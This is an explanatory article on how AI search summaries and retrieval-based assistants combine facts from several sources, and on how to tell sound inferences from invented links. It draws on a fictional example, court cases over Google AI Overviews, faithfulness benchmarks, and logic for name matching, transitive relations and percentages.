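# When an AI combines sources: telling valid inference from invented connections

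## What can go wrong when an AI joins facts from different documents?

Many AI systems answer questions from documents they have just looked up. Search engines that show a written summary above their results do this, as do assistants that companies connect to their own files. An answer often combines several documents and includes statements that appear in none of them. Such a statement may be a correct conclusion from the documents taken together, or the model may have used real details to invent a connection between people, companies or events.

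Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation. When a user types a question, the system searches for matching documents or passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer. Many products add links to parts of the answer so that readers can look up where a statement came from. A source is a document that the model receives or retrieves in this way and should base its answer on.

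The search component selects passages that resemble the question, but they may be about different people or events. A search for a name, for example, can return passages about anyone with that name. The model then writes new sentences. It has usually been trained to stay close to the passages, but nothing in the procedure ensures that they support every sentence it writes.

Researchers call a model's output a hallucination when it is fluent but false or unsupported by its sources. A statement can have one of these faults without the other. In a test for the *New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi checked Google's search summaries when they ran on the model Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the summaries answered correctly 91 percent of the time, but the pages Google linked did not support 56 percent of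 the correct answers.

Researchers commonly describe support in two ways, as entailment or as attribution. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true or, by a looser standard, is almost certainly true. A statement is attributable to its sources if a reader could correctly put "according to these sources" in front of it. People can't check every answer themselves, so developers use checkers, which are models that judge whether a text supports a statement.

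### The Keller example

Take three short sources about people and companies that are entirely fictional.

- Source A: J. Keller, finance director of Marlow Shipping, resigned in March 2024.
- Source B: A J. Keller received a fine for insider trading in June 2024.
- Source C: Orrin Holdings has wholly owned Marlow Shipping since 2019.

A user asks what has been happening in the Orrin group's management, and the model writes, "A finance director in the Orrin group resigned in March 2024." No source contains that sentence. A doesn't mention Orrin, and C doesn't mention a resignation. The sentence still follows, because Marlow has belonged to Orrin since 2019, so its finance director in March 2024 was a finance director in the Orrin group. If Orrin had bought Marlow in May 2024, the inference would fail, because Keller would have left a company outside the group.

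A cross-source claim is a statement, like this one, that depends on two or more sources and appears in none of them. Marlow Shipping is the bridge, the shared element that connects the two sources. The claim has joint support because A and C together establish it, but neither does alone.

Now suppose the model writes, "Marlow's former director was fined." The bridge this time would have to be J. Keller, but A and B have only an initial and a surname in common, which doesn't show that they refer to the same person. How likely that is depends on how common the name is and on what else the sources reveal, yet the model has stated it as fact without establishing it. This is an invented link, a relation that the model asserts but that the sources, even taken together, do not establish. Even if records of the fine later confirmed that the two Kellers are one person, the sentence would still have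 gone beyond A, B and C when the model wrote it.

"He resigned because of the investigation" relies on the same assumed identity and adds a cause. No source gives a reason for the resignation or places an investigation before it, although a resignation in March and a fine in June would fit that explanation. The pronoun is also a guess, because the sources don't indicate whether Keller is a man.

These errors are hard to catch because each fact checks out against its source. A reader will find Keller, Marlow and the resignation in A, and a Keller and a fine in B, but nothing in either document links the Keller in A to the one in B.

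### The Munich ruling

A similar mistake came before a German court in 2026. A Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history, sued over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine generates and displays with its ordinary results. On 20 and 26 January 2026, searches for the name of the house's online shop together with the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") produced overviews that linked the publishers to fraud. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word.

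The Regional Court of Munich I ruled on the case on 28 May 2026 (26 O 869/26). Its judgment, LG München I (2026), quotes overviews that began with "Yes" and went on to state that the publisher was known for dubious business practices or that there were indications of scams. They then listed signs of the alleged scam and gave advice on how to respond. According to the overviews, customers appeared to be caught in subscription traps, and the publisher sent invoices for "company listings" and "Premium Gold packages" after supposed telephone calls that had never taken place. The overviews also claimed that it changed its names and web addresses to avoid being traced and had ties to certain other companies.

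The linked pages contained much less. The first was a law firm's article warning readers about another business, and it mentioned neither publisher. The story of the invoices and the phone calls evidently came from that article. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or described a habit of switching between their names.

Google pointed to review sites and forums where customers complained about the publishers' undelivered subscriptions, unfriendly service and unjustified payment reminders, and also, by Google's account, about changes of name and web address. The judges found a good deal of dissatisfaction in the reviews with how the publishers handled orders, but no reliable evidence that customers had been tricked into subscriptions, and none of a tie to the other companies. There was probably some unflattering material about the publishers and certainly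 damning material about other companies, and the overviews presented the two as one story. The judgment does not explain the failure technically, but a query that pairs a company's name with the word "scam" is likely to fetch pages about the company and pages about scams, whoever ran them.

Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information, so it should be liable only after someone notified it of an obvious violation, as German case law provides for ordinary search results. LG München I disagreed and held Google directly liable. The judges reasoned that an overview is Google's own content because the system evaluates what it finds and writes an answer in its own words under its own headings. Above all, the overviews contained statements that were not in the search results, which the judges described as new statements based on evaluating and linking the contents of different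 websites.

They added that Google could check such statements, at least by comparing the overview with the underlying pages, and had not done so even after the publishers complained. Google's counsel argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI output blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a person who makes a statement remains liable for it even if further research could disprove it, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to verify every overview.

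The court also made an argument that applies particularly to invented links. When a web page contains a false accusation, the victim can take action against its author. But when the accusation arises only from joining several pages, none of their authors made it. The court observed that if Google were not liable either, the victim would have nobody to hold responsible. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood itself ordinary and the theory of liability new. For people who build such systems, the ordinariness is more worrying, because a common kind of error was enough to produce the case.

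The court granted an interim injunction in preliminary proceedings, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. In such proceedings, a party has to make its facts credible but doesn't have to prove them fully. The publishers did so with a sworn statement that they had no connection to the other companies. Google offered no substantive rebuttal, so the court treated the connection as untrue for the purposes of the case. The disputed texts had by then disappeared from the search page, but the judges saw no assurance that the algorithms would not produce them again.

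The publishers also wanted to stop Google from stating that they worked with a debt-collection company. The court refused this request because it did not think such a claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the sworn statement did not cover the point. A court in a case like this considers whether a claim is false and harmful, which is a separate question from whether the sources establish it. An invented but harmless link may therefore give nobody grounds to sue.

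Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal, as Foo reported for Reuters in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate. A higher court may decide the liability question differently, but in its announced objections Google does not claim that the linked pages contained the connection.

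### Another man's criminal record

A shared surname seems to have led Google's AI Overview to attribute another person's criminal record to Ashley MacIsaac, a prize-winning fiddler from Cape Breton, Canada. The overview falsely listed him as having convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child over the internet, and as being on the national sex offender registry. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled his 19 December concert because of these claims. It later apologised publicly and acknowledged that it had acted on incorrect information.

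Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him* reports MacIsaac's explanation that the claims came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* also traces the record to another person, from Newfoundland. If that is right, the overview repeated the Keller error with weaker evidence of a match than a shared initial and surname. Google said at the time, in general terms, that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context" and that it uses such examples to improve them.

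In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for 1.5 million dollars. The statement of claim, excerpted by CKOM, blamed the overview's "defective design" and argued that Google should be no less liable because software, rather than a human spokesperson, had made the allegations. MacIsaac said Google had itself published the allegations, rather than passing on someone else's story as a search engine does. The Munich judges made much the same argument a few weeks later.

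No court ruled on that argument, because MacIsaac ended the suit in July, according to CBC's *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary* (2026). The notice of discontinuance is dated 29 July and gives no reason, Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. The case therefore leaves open who is responsible for a mistaken identity. It does show how easily such a mistake can have consequences, since the First Nation cancelled the concert because of the summary.

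### The cost of never combining sources

A cautious developer might decide that an assistant should never combine sources, and that each sentence of an answer should restate one document and link to it. This rule, if the model followed it, would have prevented the false connection in Munich and probably the one in Nova Scotia.

It would also rule out the sentence about the Orrin group. If asked whether any finance director in the group left in 2024, an assistant of this kind will find nothing about Orrin in A and nothing about departures in C. It will report that the sources do not answer the question, although two of them together do. With other documents, failing to combine them could be dangerous. For example, a patient's medication list might contain a certain drug, a laboratory report might show that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the drug's leaflet might warn against giving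 it to people with failing kidneys. None of the three documents alone shows that the drug is dangerous for this patient. People often give an assistant several documents because the answer is spread across them.

The rule also wouldn't stop readers from inventing links themselves. If an assistant writes "J. Keller resigned in March" and then "J. Keller received a fine in June", many readers will connect the two events even though the assistant didn't. The Munich publishers asked the court to prohibit the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. LG München I refused because neither overview contained that statement, and the court regarded it as at most a conclusion that readers might draw. Under German law, an implied claim can be unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers cannot avoid inferring.

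A better answer about Keller would mention both events and add that the sources don't establish whether they concern the same person. To write that, a model has to compare A and B and notice what is missing, which a ban on combining sources would forbid. Google's system later did something similar. During the Munich dispute, the same kind of search began to produce overviews that explicitly warned against confusing the publisher with the dubious company mentioned in a similar context. Unless one of the linked pages contained that warning, it was also a claim made by combining sources, and it needed support as much as the accusation did.

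## Where is the line between an inference and an invention?

Encyclopedia editors, logicians and the researchers who build checkers all have rules for what a writer may conclude from sources, but some are much stricter than others. A Wikipedia editor would have to delete the sentence about the Orrin group, even though it follows from its sources. Three sentences from the Keller example show how the rules differ: the resignation claim ("A finance director in the Orrin group resigned in March 2024"), the fine claim ("Marlow's former director was fined") and the motive claim ("He resigned because of the investigation").

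### From Wikipedia's rule to "strongly implied"

Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, an editor may not combine published material in a way that "reaches or implies a conclusion not clearly stated by the sources". If one source supplies A and another supplies B, an editor may not combine them to conclude C unless some source already states C. All three Keller claims fail under this policy. Even the resignation claim fails, however obvious the connection is, because no source mentions both Orrin and the resignation.

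The word "implies" extends the ban to conclusions that an article only suggests. Wikipedia's *No original research/sandbox*, a draft version of the policy, has an example sentence that puts the United Nations' stated aim of keeping the peace next to a count of 160 wars since its founding, and leaves readers to draw the conclusion. By the same reasoning, an article couldn't report J. Keller's resignation and J. Keller's fine side by side. German law, as the Munich court applied it, is more lenient towards such implied claims.

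The policy exempts simple calculations, so an editor who knows that Orrin has owned Marlow since 2019 and that Keller resigned in 2024 may subtract one year from the other. The exemption implies that some conclusions are safe enough not to need a published source, and the resignation claim looks about as safe as the subtraction. Wikipedia's line therefore depends more on the kind of reasoning than on the risk of error. This is sensible for an encyclopedia written by strangers, because editors who disagree about whether C follows can look for a source that states it instead of arguing.

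Strict entailment is a more permissive standard. It accepts a statement that no source contains, as long as the statement must be true whenever the sources are. A and C together entail the resignation claim if "Marlow Shipping" is the same company in both and C dates from March 2024 or later. If C was written in 2022, the words "has wholly owned since 2019" don't establish that the ownership continued for the next two years. Very few sentences pass without conditions like these, which is a good reason to accept the looser version of entailment, where the statement only has to be almost certain. The fine claim and the motive claim fail both versions because each assumes that the two Kellers are the same person.

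*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin and colleagues, 2023) counts a statement as "attributable to identified sources" if a generic hearer would affirm "According to these sources, [statement]". The statement must first make sense on its own, so annotators judge whether they can understand it before they judge whether the sources support it. The motive claim has trouble at this first step, because the sources contain nothing that "he" and "the investigation" could refer to. Such sentences are common. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues collected examples from 14 test datasets for checkers. They had a model read each statement without its document and discarded about 42 percent of the examples, mostly for reasons like this. One discarded statement was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't make clear what "this" is.

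The standard of Rashkin and colleagues is still widely used. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a recent checker, defines a faithful claim in almost the same way, as one that a "generic reader" would affirm as true according to the document. Such a reader would accept the resignation claim. The definition doesn't settle whether they would accept the fine claim, because a hurried reader would see the same name twice within three months and agree, while a careful one would notice that only an initial and a surname match.

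The loosest standard in common use appears in the instructions that researchers write for checkers. *FactAlign* (2024), on training models to be more factual, has its checker accept a statement without explicit support if it is "strongly implied" by the supplied knowledge. In *FactReasoner* (2025), on assessing long answers, a statement counts as supported if the evidence "strongly implies or directly supports" it. Neither instruction specifies how strong the implication must be. A checker could reasonably accept the fine claim, because a finance director is well placed to trade on inside information and the dates fit. The right verdict on that claim is "undecided", which the *FactReasoner* checker can give, but the *FactAlign* checker has to choose between "supported" and "not supported".

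So the resignation claim passes every standard except Wikipedia's. The fine claim can wrongly pass once the verdict depends on someone's impression of how well the pieces fit.

### Separating the document from what everyone knows

All of these standards leave open how much general knowledge a reader may use. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) centred their definitions on this question in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. They built VeriGray, a collection of machine-written summaries in which two graduate students labelled every sentence by its relation to the original document.

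In their notation, D is the document, s is a sentence of the summary, and E is knowledge about the world. They exclude knowledge of language from E because they treat it as part of understanding any document. The sign ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", ¬s is the negation of s, and E ∪ D is world knowledge and the document combined. They assume that D and E do not contradict each other.

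| Class | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The document entails the sentence and contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in it | D ⊨ s, with a counterpart in D for each part of s |
| Implicitly supported | The document entails the sentence, but some part of the sentence has no equivalent there | D ⊨ s, without a counterpart for every part |
| Dependent on outside knowledge | The document alone does not entail the sentence, but the document and world knowledge together do | D ⊭ s and E ∪ D ⊨ s |
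| Fabricated | The document does not contradict the sentence, but even with world knowledge added it does not entail it | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s |
| Contradicting | The document entails that the sentence is false | D ⊨ ¬s |
| Ambiguous | The sentence or the document has several readings, which lead to different classes | No single formula |

A further class takes in sentences without factual content, such as an offer to explain more.

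An article reports that the American city of Eugene got the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, and that Osaka got the 2007 event the same way. A summary of the article added that this was "not the first time". The article doesn't state this, but it supports it implicitly, because the claim must be true if the article is.

Some inferences depend on outside knowledge. An article about Jack Nicklaus mentions that in 1963 he became the youngest person yet to put on a green jacket, and that he had six by 1986. A summary turned this into six victories in the Masters Tournament. The summary is correct, since the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but the article never explains the custom. Competent readers could therefore disagree about whether the article supports the summary. A golf fan would call it fully supported, while someone who has never watched golf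 would wonder where the Masters came from.

One of the fabricated sentences came from a summary of the same article. Nicklaus hit a hole-in-one on a day when the players made five between them, two of them by Camilo Villegas, which equalled a record from 2002. According to the summary, Villegas "stole the show by scoring two holes-in-one, tying the record". Villegas did score two, but the record was for the whole field's five. The sentence connects two true details in a way the article doesn't, so a model can invent a connection even when it has only one document.

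The annotators looked up outside knowledge with a search engine and had to cite a web page for it. Under these definitions, if a public register showed that the two Kellers are the same person, the claim about the fine would move from "fabricated" to "dependent on outside knowledge", even if the register was in neither the model's training data nor its sources. This second class therefore includes both facts that any golf fan could supply and guesses that happen to be right. That is acceptable in a study of where annotators may differ, but a system that should answer from its sources has still invented a link when it makes a guess that happens to be right.

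VeriGray contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. About 61 percent were explicitly supported, 13 percent were implicitly supported, 9 percent depended on outside knowledge, and fewer than 1 percent were ambiguous. About 15 percent were unfaithful, with fabrications making up 12 percent of all sentences and contradictions the rest. The unfaithful share was about 32 percent for the small model Qwen3-8B, 6 percent for GPT-5, and 3 percent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

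By these percentages, a rule that allowed only explicit restatement would remove the fabricated sentences, but also a slightly larger number that the documents do entail. The choice of standard also changes a model's measured error rate. A further 16 percent of GPT-5's sentences fell into the two uncertain classes, nearly all of them presumably because of outside knowledge. Counting those sentences as errors raises its error rate from about 6 percent to about 22 percent. VeriGray doesn't measure how often models join separate documents wrongly, because each summary had a single source document.

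### Joint support

Ding and colleagues define their classes for one document. The extension to several sources given here is this reference's own. Let the sources be d₁, d₂, and so on up to dₙ, and let U be all of them taken together. A claim s has joint support if

U ⊨ s, and dᵢ ⊭ s for every single source dᵢ.

Given sources A, B and C, the claim about the resignation meets both conditions. The claim about the fine fails the first, so the sources don't jointly support it, however they are arranged.

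In the leave-one-out test, you remove one source at a time and check whether the rest still entail a supported claim, which shows which sources the claim needs. The resignation claim still follows without B, but it doesn't follow if either A or C is removed, so an answer that contains it should cite both A and C. If the answer cited only A, the reader would find a page that never mentions Orrin.

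The test can fail when sources repeat each other, as search results often do. Suppose a trade magazine also reports that Orrin has owned Marlow since 2019. Removing either C or the magazine then leaves the claim supported, because the other source reports the same fact. Only A appears to be necessary, although A alone is not enough. Getting the right answer requires finding the smallest sets of sources that entail the claim, which here are A with C and A with the magazine. Checking every set takes far more work than the leave-one-out test, since ten sources require only ten removals but form 1,023 non-empty sets. A practical system would therefore first group the sources that report the same fact and then remove each group as a whole.

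A claim can have joint support without being an inference. "Keller resigned in March 2024, and Orrin has owned Marlow since 2019" needs both A and C, but it only puts two reports into one sentence. VeriGray's distinction between explicit and implicit support helps here. Each half of that sentence has an equivalent in a source, whereas nothing in A or C corresponds to a resignation within the Orrin group. Only the claim about the Orrin group requires checking whether the relation carries over from one source to the next, as membership in a group does and many other relations do not.

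The definition also requires the sources to agree with each other, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement. If one source says Orrin owned Marlow throughout and another says Orrin sold it in 2023, together they would formally support the resignation claim, its opposite and anything else. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by removing documents that contradicted themselves. A search engine can't do that, because disagreement between websites is common and often interesting. When sources conflict on a fact that a claim depends on, they don't jointly support the claim in any useful sense, and the answer should report the conflict.

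### Why annotators disagree

People who label sentences as supported or unsupported often disagree, and carelessness explains only some of the differences. Seo and colleagues had four language models judge 1,749 examples from the 14 sets of test data, after removing statements that nobody could interpret. Two people then rechecked the 344 examples where a model disagreed with the existing label and three further model-based checks found its reasoning sound. They found that the original label was wrong in 117 cases (about 7 percent of all examples), the example was ambiguous in 159 (about 9 percent), and the models were plainly mistaken in 68. Nobody rechecked the examples on which the models and the original annotators agreed, so the true number of doubtful labels may well be higher.

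The largest group of ambiguous examples, about 38 percent, involved incomplete or indirect documents. Seo and colleagues give the example of a statement that includes a person's full name when the document doesn't. This resembles the Keller problem and suggests that people disagree about a bridge even when they have time to study it. About 30 percent of the ambiguous examples concerned wording, and 20 percent concerned knowledge missing from the document. Most of the rest concerned rounding, such as whether "1000" is an acceptable version of "1000.3".

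In an item about football, missing knowledge and unclear context occur together. Only someone who knows that "Red Devils" and "United" are both names for Manchester United can confirm the statement. The model linked the two names and accepted the statement. A human annotator who didn't know the names would have rejected it with equally good reason. The Keller sources raise a similar problem because they use one name for what may be two people. In both cases, the verdict depends on whether the sources refer to the same team or person, which the text doesn't state.

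Ambiguous wording can also make it unclear whether a source supports a claim. VeriGray includes a summary in which a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The protests took place in 2007, so the sentence is correct if the year refers to them, but the document doesn't support it if the year refers to the relocation. More knowledge of the world wouldn't settle which reading is right, because the sentence itself is ambiguous.

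Researchers have tried to account for such cases with additional labels. FaithBench, the set of summaries by Bao and colleagues (2025) from which VeriGray took its documents, has a "benign" class. As Ding and colleagues quote the definition, it covers hallucinations that a reader would accept or welcome because world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports them. Another class, "questionable", is for cases where the label may depend on whom one asks. The benign class allows for harmless additions, but it groups conclusions that follow logically with facts from outside the document, and both count as hallucinations. The resignation claim would presumably be labelled a benign hallucination, although it contains no error.

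Ding and colleagues relabelled several FaithBench sentences to show how much verdicts can differ. In the hole-in-one case, they found a plain fabrication where one of four annotators had chosen "benign" and two had chosen "questionable". All the annotators accepted the year in a summary's reference to the "2014 Man Booker Prize", but the document mentions only that it was the prize's 46th year, so the date depends on outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues' own labels are also open to argument. In one article, Turkey insists that a jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", which a summary changed to Syrian airspace. The FaithBench annotators all rejected the change. Ding and colleagues call the sentence ambiguous because "its" could refer to more than one country, but that reading seems strained when the sentence has named only Turkey.

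Annotators may also be answering different questions without noticing. One person asks whether the sources support a statement, and another asks whether it is true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two criteria out as formulas. Let R be the reference text and c any single claim in an answer. The answer counts as a hallucination

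- under the faithfulness criterion, if R ⊭ c for at least one claim c;
- under the correctness criterion, if at least one claim c either contradicts the reference (R ⊨ ¬c) or is a specific factual claim that is false.

An answer that is right and adds a true detail missing from the reference meets the correctness criterion but fails the faithfulness one. The claim about the fine would be such a case if the two Kellers turned out to be one person. The formulas also allow an answer to be faithful but false, which would happen if Source A had the wrong month for the resignation and the answer repeated it.

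Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers to quiz-like questions for correctness and a second person independently label 300 of them. Their agreement reached 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Automated methods agreed with the human labels much less, and many made one type of error far more often than the other. When the researchers told the judging models to assess correctness instead of faithfulness, agreement with the human labels improved for most combinations of judging model and answering model. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes therefore arose because they had been told to assess faithfulness while the people were labelling correctness.

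Valjakka and colleagues point out that faithfulness is often the intended criterion for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents, and they don't conclude that it is the wrong one. In those settings the reader sees links and takes them as evidence. When the linked page doesn't support a true statement, the reader can't tell that statement from a false one, so it made sense to count unsupported answers separately from wrong ones in the test of Google's summaries.

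### Conclusions that are likely but uncertain

A journalist looking into Marlow would want to know about the fine even though nobody has shown that it concerns the same Keller, so leaving it out would be safe but unhelpful. A model can legitimately mention the possible connection if it presents it as an inference and states the premise it depends on: "If the two Kellers are the same person, Marlow's former finance director received a fine for insider trading three months after resigning."

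Unlike the fine claim, this sentence meets the standard of strict entailment. A and B don't establish that the two Kellers are the same, and they don't establish that Marlow's former director received a fine. They do establish that the second follows from the first. The general rule in logic is that, for a premise p and a conclusion s,

U ∪ {p} ⊨ s exactly when U ⊨ (p → s).

If the sources would entail a conclusion once a premise is added, they already entail that if the premise is true, so is the conclusion. By stating the premise, the writer turns an unsupported claim into a supported one and lets the reader judge the premise. Adding that the Masters winner receives a green jacket repairs the golf summary in the same way, because readers can then check the missing step.

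An "if" sentence can also be an insinuation. "If the publisher is behind the fake invoices, it has defrauded its customers" is true of any publisher. Words like "may" and "appears" have the same problem, since almost anything may be true. The Munich overviews hedged several of their accusations this way, but that did little to help the publishers. A premise that connects a person with an offence needs its own evidence, and the reader needs to know how strong that evidence is.

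Intelligence analysts face this problem because they have to draw conclusions from incomplete reports for people who will act on them. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Director of National Intelligence in 2015, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. The directive also defines some words as ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99 percent.

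Under these ranges, a chain of likely steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. Suppose further evidence made it 70 percent probable that the two Kellers are the same person, and that, if they are, there is a 60 percent chance that the investigation caused the resignation. An analyst could call each step "likely". But the motive claim depends on both, so its probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, which the directive would describe as "unlikely". A model that reports only the last step may present as fact a claim that is more probably false than true.

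A model with only A and B has no good way to arrive at a number like 70 percent, because it doesn't know how many people named J. Keller might have received such a fine. It can still report that the initial and surname match and that the fine came three months after the resignation, but that B doesn't name the employer of the person fined. This is more useful than the word "possibly", because the journalist then knows which detail to look up.

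Ding and colleagues give their checkers a similar rule. A summary may express something more weakly or with less certainty than the document does, but if any part of a sentence is stronger or more certain, the checker should consider the sentence fabricated. The rule also applies to reported speech. When a document quotes an identifiable source, a summary may state the content with confidence, but when the document relies on an anonymous source, the summary has to convey the uncertainty.

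AI developers have written comparable expectations into their guidelines for model behavior. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the errors a model might make, and names expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to invented links because the user's question sometimes already contains the link. A user who asks why Keller resigned after the investigation has already mentioned the investigation, much as the word "scam" came from the search queries in the Munich case.

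The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

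Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also rules out deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. This would rule out putting the resignation and the fine next to each other to suggest a connection, even though each sentence would pass an entailment check. A model that did this unintentionally would leave the reader with the same false impression. To avoid that, it would first have to recognise that it is assuming the two Kellers are the same person.

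## When do two connected facts justify a third?

In many cross-source claims, one document connects A with B, another connects B with C, and the writer concludes something about A and C. The conclusion follows only if B is the same thing in both documents, the two relations are of a kind that combine, and both hold at the same time and within the same limits. Statistical links must meet further conditions, because A can be positively correlated with B, and B with C, while A and C are uncorrelated or even negatively correlated.

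### Matching names

Suppose 40 people in a country share a name. One document is about one of them, and a second document gives the same name but no other detail. If each of the 40 is equally likely to be the person in the second document, the probability that both documents are about the same person is 1 in 40.

Now suppose both documents also give an occupation, the same one in each, and 1 person in 200 has it. If the documents are accurate, the right person is certain to match. Each of the other 39 has a 1 in 200 chance of matching by coincidence, so the probability that the documents concern one person is

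1 / (1 + 39 × 1/200) = 1 / 1.195 ≈ 0.84.

The probability that a match is correct depends on how many strangers could have matched, as well as on the chance that any one of them would. If 400 people had the name instead of 40, the same occupation would leave that probability at only about 33 percent. Someone who argues that the match must be 99.5 percent certain because a coincidence has only a 1 in 200 chance is confusing the chance that a particular stranger would match with the chance that someone who matches is a stranger. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

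The calculation is easier to extend using odds. The name alone gives odds of 1 to 39, and the occupation multiplies them by 200, giving 200 to 39. If both documents also mention the same home town, where 1 person in 10 lives, and the town is unrelated to the occupation, the odds rise by another factor of 10 and the probability reaches 98 percent. But if the town is a financial centre where half of all people in that occupation live, a coincidental match on occupation would often match on the town too. The town then only doubles the odds, and the probability is 91 percent.

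The 40 people are also rarely equally likely to be the right person to begin with. A fine for insider trading is more likely to have gone to a finance director than to a bus driver of the same name, so the probability in the Keller example is probably higher than a count of namesakes suggests. A conflicting detail can be far more decisive than a matching one, since two different dates of birth would rule out a match unless one is wrong.

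Names for things other than people can cause the same problem. A car maker's name may refer to the brand or to the whole corporate group. One study of "depression" may have recruited patients with a diagnosis while another used a questionnaire that anybody could fill in, so a finding from one study may not apply to the people in the other.

### Relations that carry across

Even if two facts certainly share an entity, they don't justify a third when the relation they describe isn't transitive. A relation is transitive, as Paulos (2010) explains in *Who's Counting*, if it holds between X and Z whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z. Some everyday relations are transitive, but many aren't.

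| Relation of A to B and of B to C | What follows about A and C |
|---|---|
| Earlier than | A is earlier than C |
| Wholly owned by | C wholly owns A, through B |
| Part of | Usually that A is part of C |
| Mother of | A is C's grandmother |
| Knows | Nothing |
| Sued | Nothing |
| Is associated with | Nothing definite |

Inferences from "part of" are reliable for places and objects. If a room is part of a floor and the floor is part of a building, the room is part of the building. But a violinist's thumb is part of the violinist, and the violinist is part of an orchestra, yet we wouldn't call the thumb part of the orchestra, because "part of" has changed its meaning from physical part to member.

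If C owns B and B owns A, an AI can safely infer that C owns A only when both stakes are complete. If each stake is 60 percent, C can probably control A by outvoting everyone else at each step, but its economic share in A is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The AI could therefore reasonably conclude that C controls A, but not that C owns most of it.

The phrase "is associated with" causes the most trouble because it can stand for almost any relation. A company may be associated with its auditor, and the auditor with a former employee who went to prison. Even if both statements are true, a reader can't infer anything about the company from the former employee's imprisonment. If two associations were enough to justify a third, nearly any two businesses in a city could be connected.

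Many good inferences don't need a transitive relation. They combine two relations into a third. For example, the mother of someone's mother is their grandmother. The conclusion about the Orrin group came from combining "finance director of" with "wholly owned by". The facts "Weber is a director of the company" and "the company paid a fine" also share a bridge, the company, but they don't imply that Weber paid a fine, because a company's penalties don't automatically pass to its directors.

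The grammar of two sentences doesn't reveal whether they justify a third. In *Against logical form*, Johnson-Laird (2010) argues that everyday reasoning depends on the meanings of words, context and general knowledge. People readily infer from "if there is a triangle, there is no circle" and "there is a circle" that there is no triangle. They are much less willing to infer from "if she played a musical instrument, she didn't play a flute" and "she played a flute" that she played no instrument, because they know that a flute is an instrument. Even inferences about "on the right of" depend on the setting. If A is on B's right and B is on C's right, then A is on C's right when they sit on a bench, but may not be at a round table, where a few steps to the right lead back to the first person.

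Dates can rule out an inference that two connected facts would otherwise support. This would happen if Orrin had bought Marlow only after the resignation. Similarly, someone who met a friend on Tuesday can't have caught an infection from that friend at that meeting if the friend first became infected on Wednesday.

Scope matters in a similar way. If a regulator has approved a drug for adults with a disease, and a clinic treats that disease only in children, the approval doesn't cover the clinic's patients. Words such as "all" and "some" also limit what can be concluded. If all of an airline's pilots passed an exam, and some people who passed it cheated, there may still be no cheats among the pilots. If everyone who passed had cheated, it would follow that the pilots had too.

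### Percentages and correlations

Two percentages about the same group allow a conclusion, but usually a vague one. Suppose one report finds that 70 percent of a firm's employees work from home, and another that 60 percent have children. Out of 100 employees, 30 don't work from home. At most 30 of the 60 parents can be among them, so at least 30 parents work from home. At the other extreme, all 60 do. In general, if shares p and q of a group have two characteristics, the share with both lies between

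max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

With shares of 60 and 70 percent, the overlap is between 30 and 60 percent. Multiplying the shares gives 42 percent, which would be right only if having children made no difference to where people work. A writer who reported 42 percent as a finding would be assuming this without evidence. With shares of 40 and 50 percent, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 40 percent, so the reports wouldn't show that anybody belongs to both groups.

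If A correlates positively with B, and B with C, A and C may still not be positively correlated. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. At 1 they move together perfectly, at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relationship. *The transitivity misconception of Pearson's correlation coefficient* (2008) tested 279 university students, and almost half wrongly assumed that two positive correlations guarantee a third.

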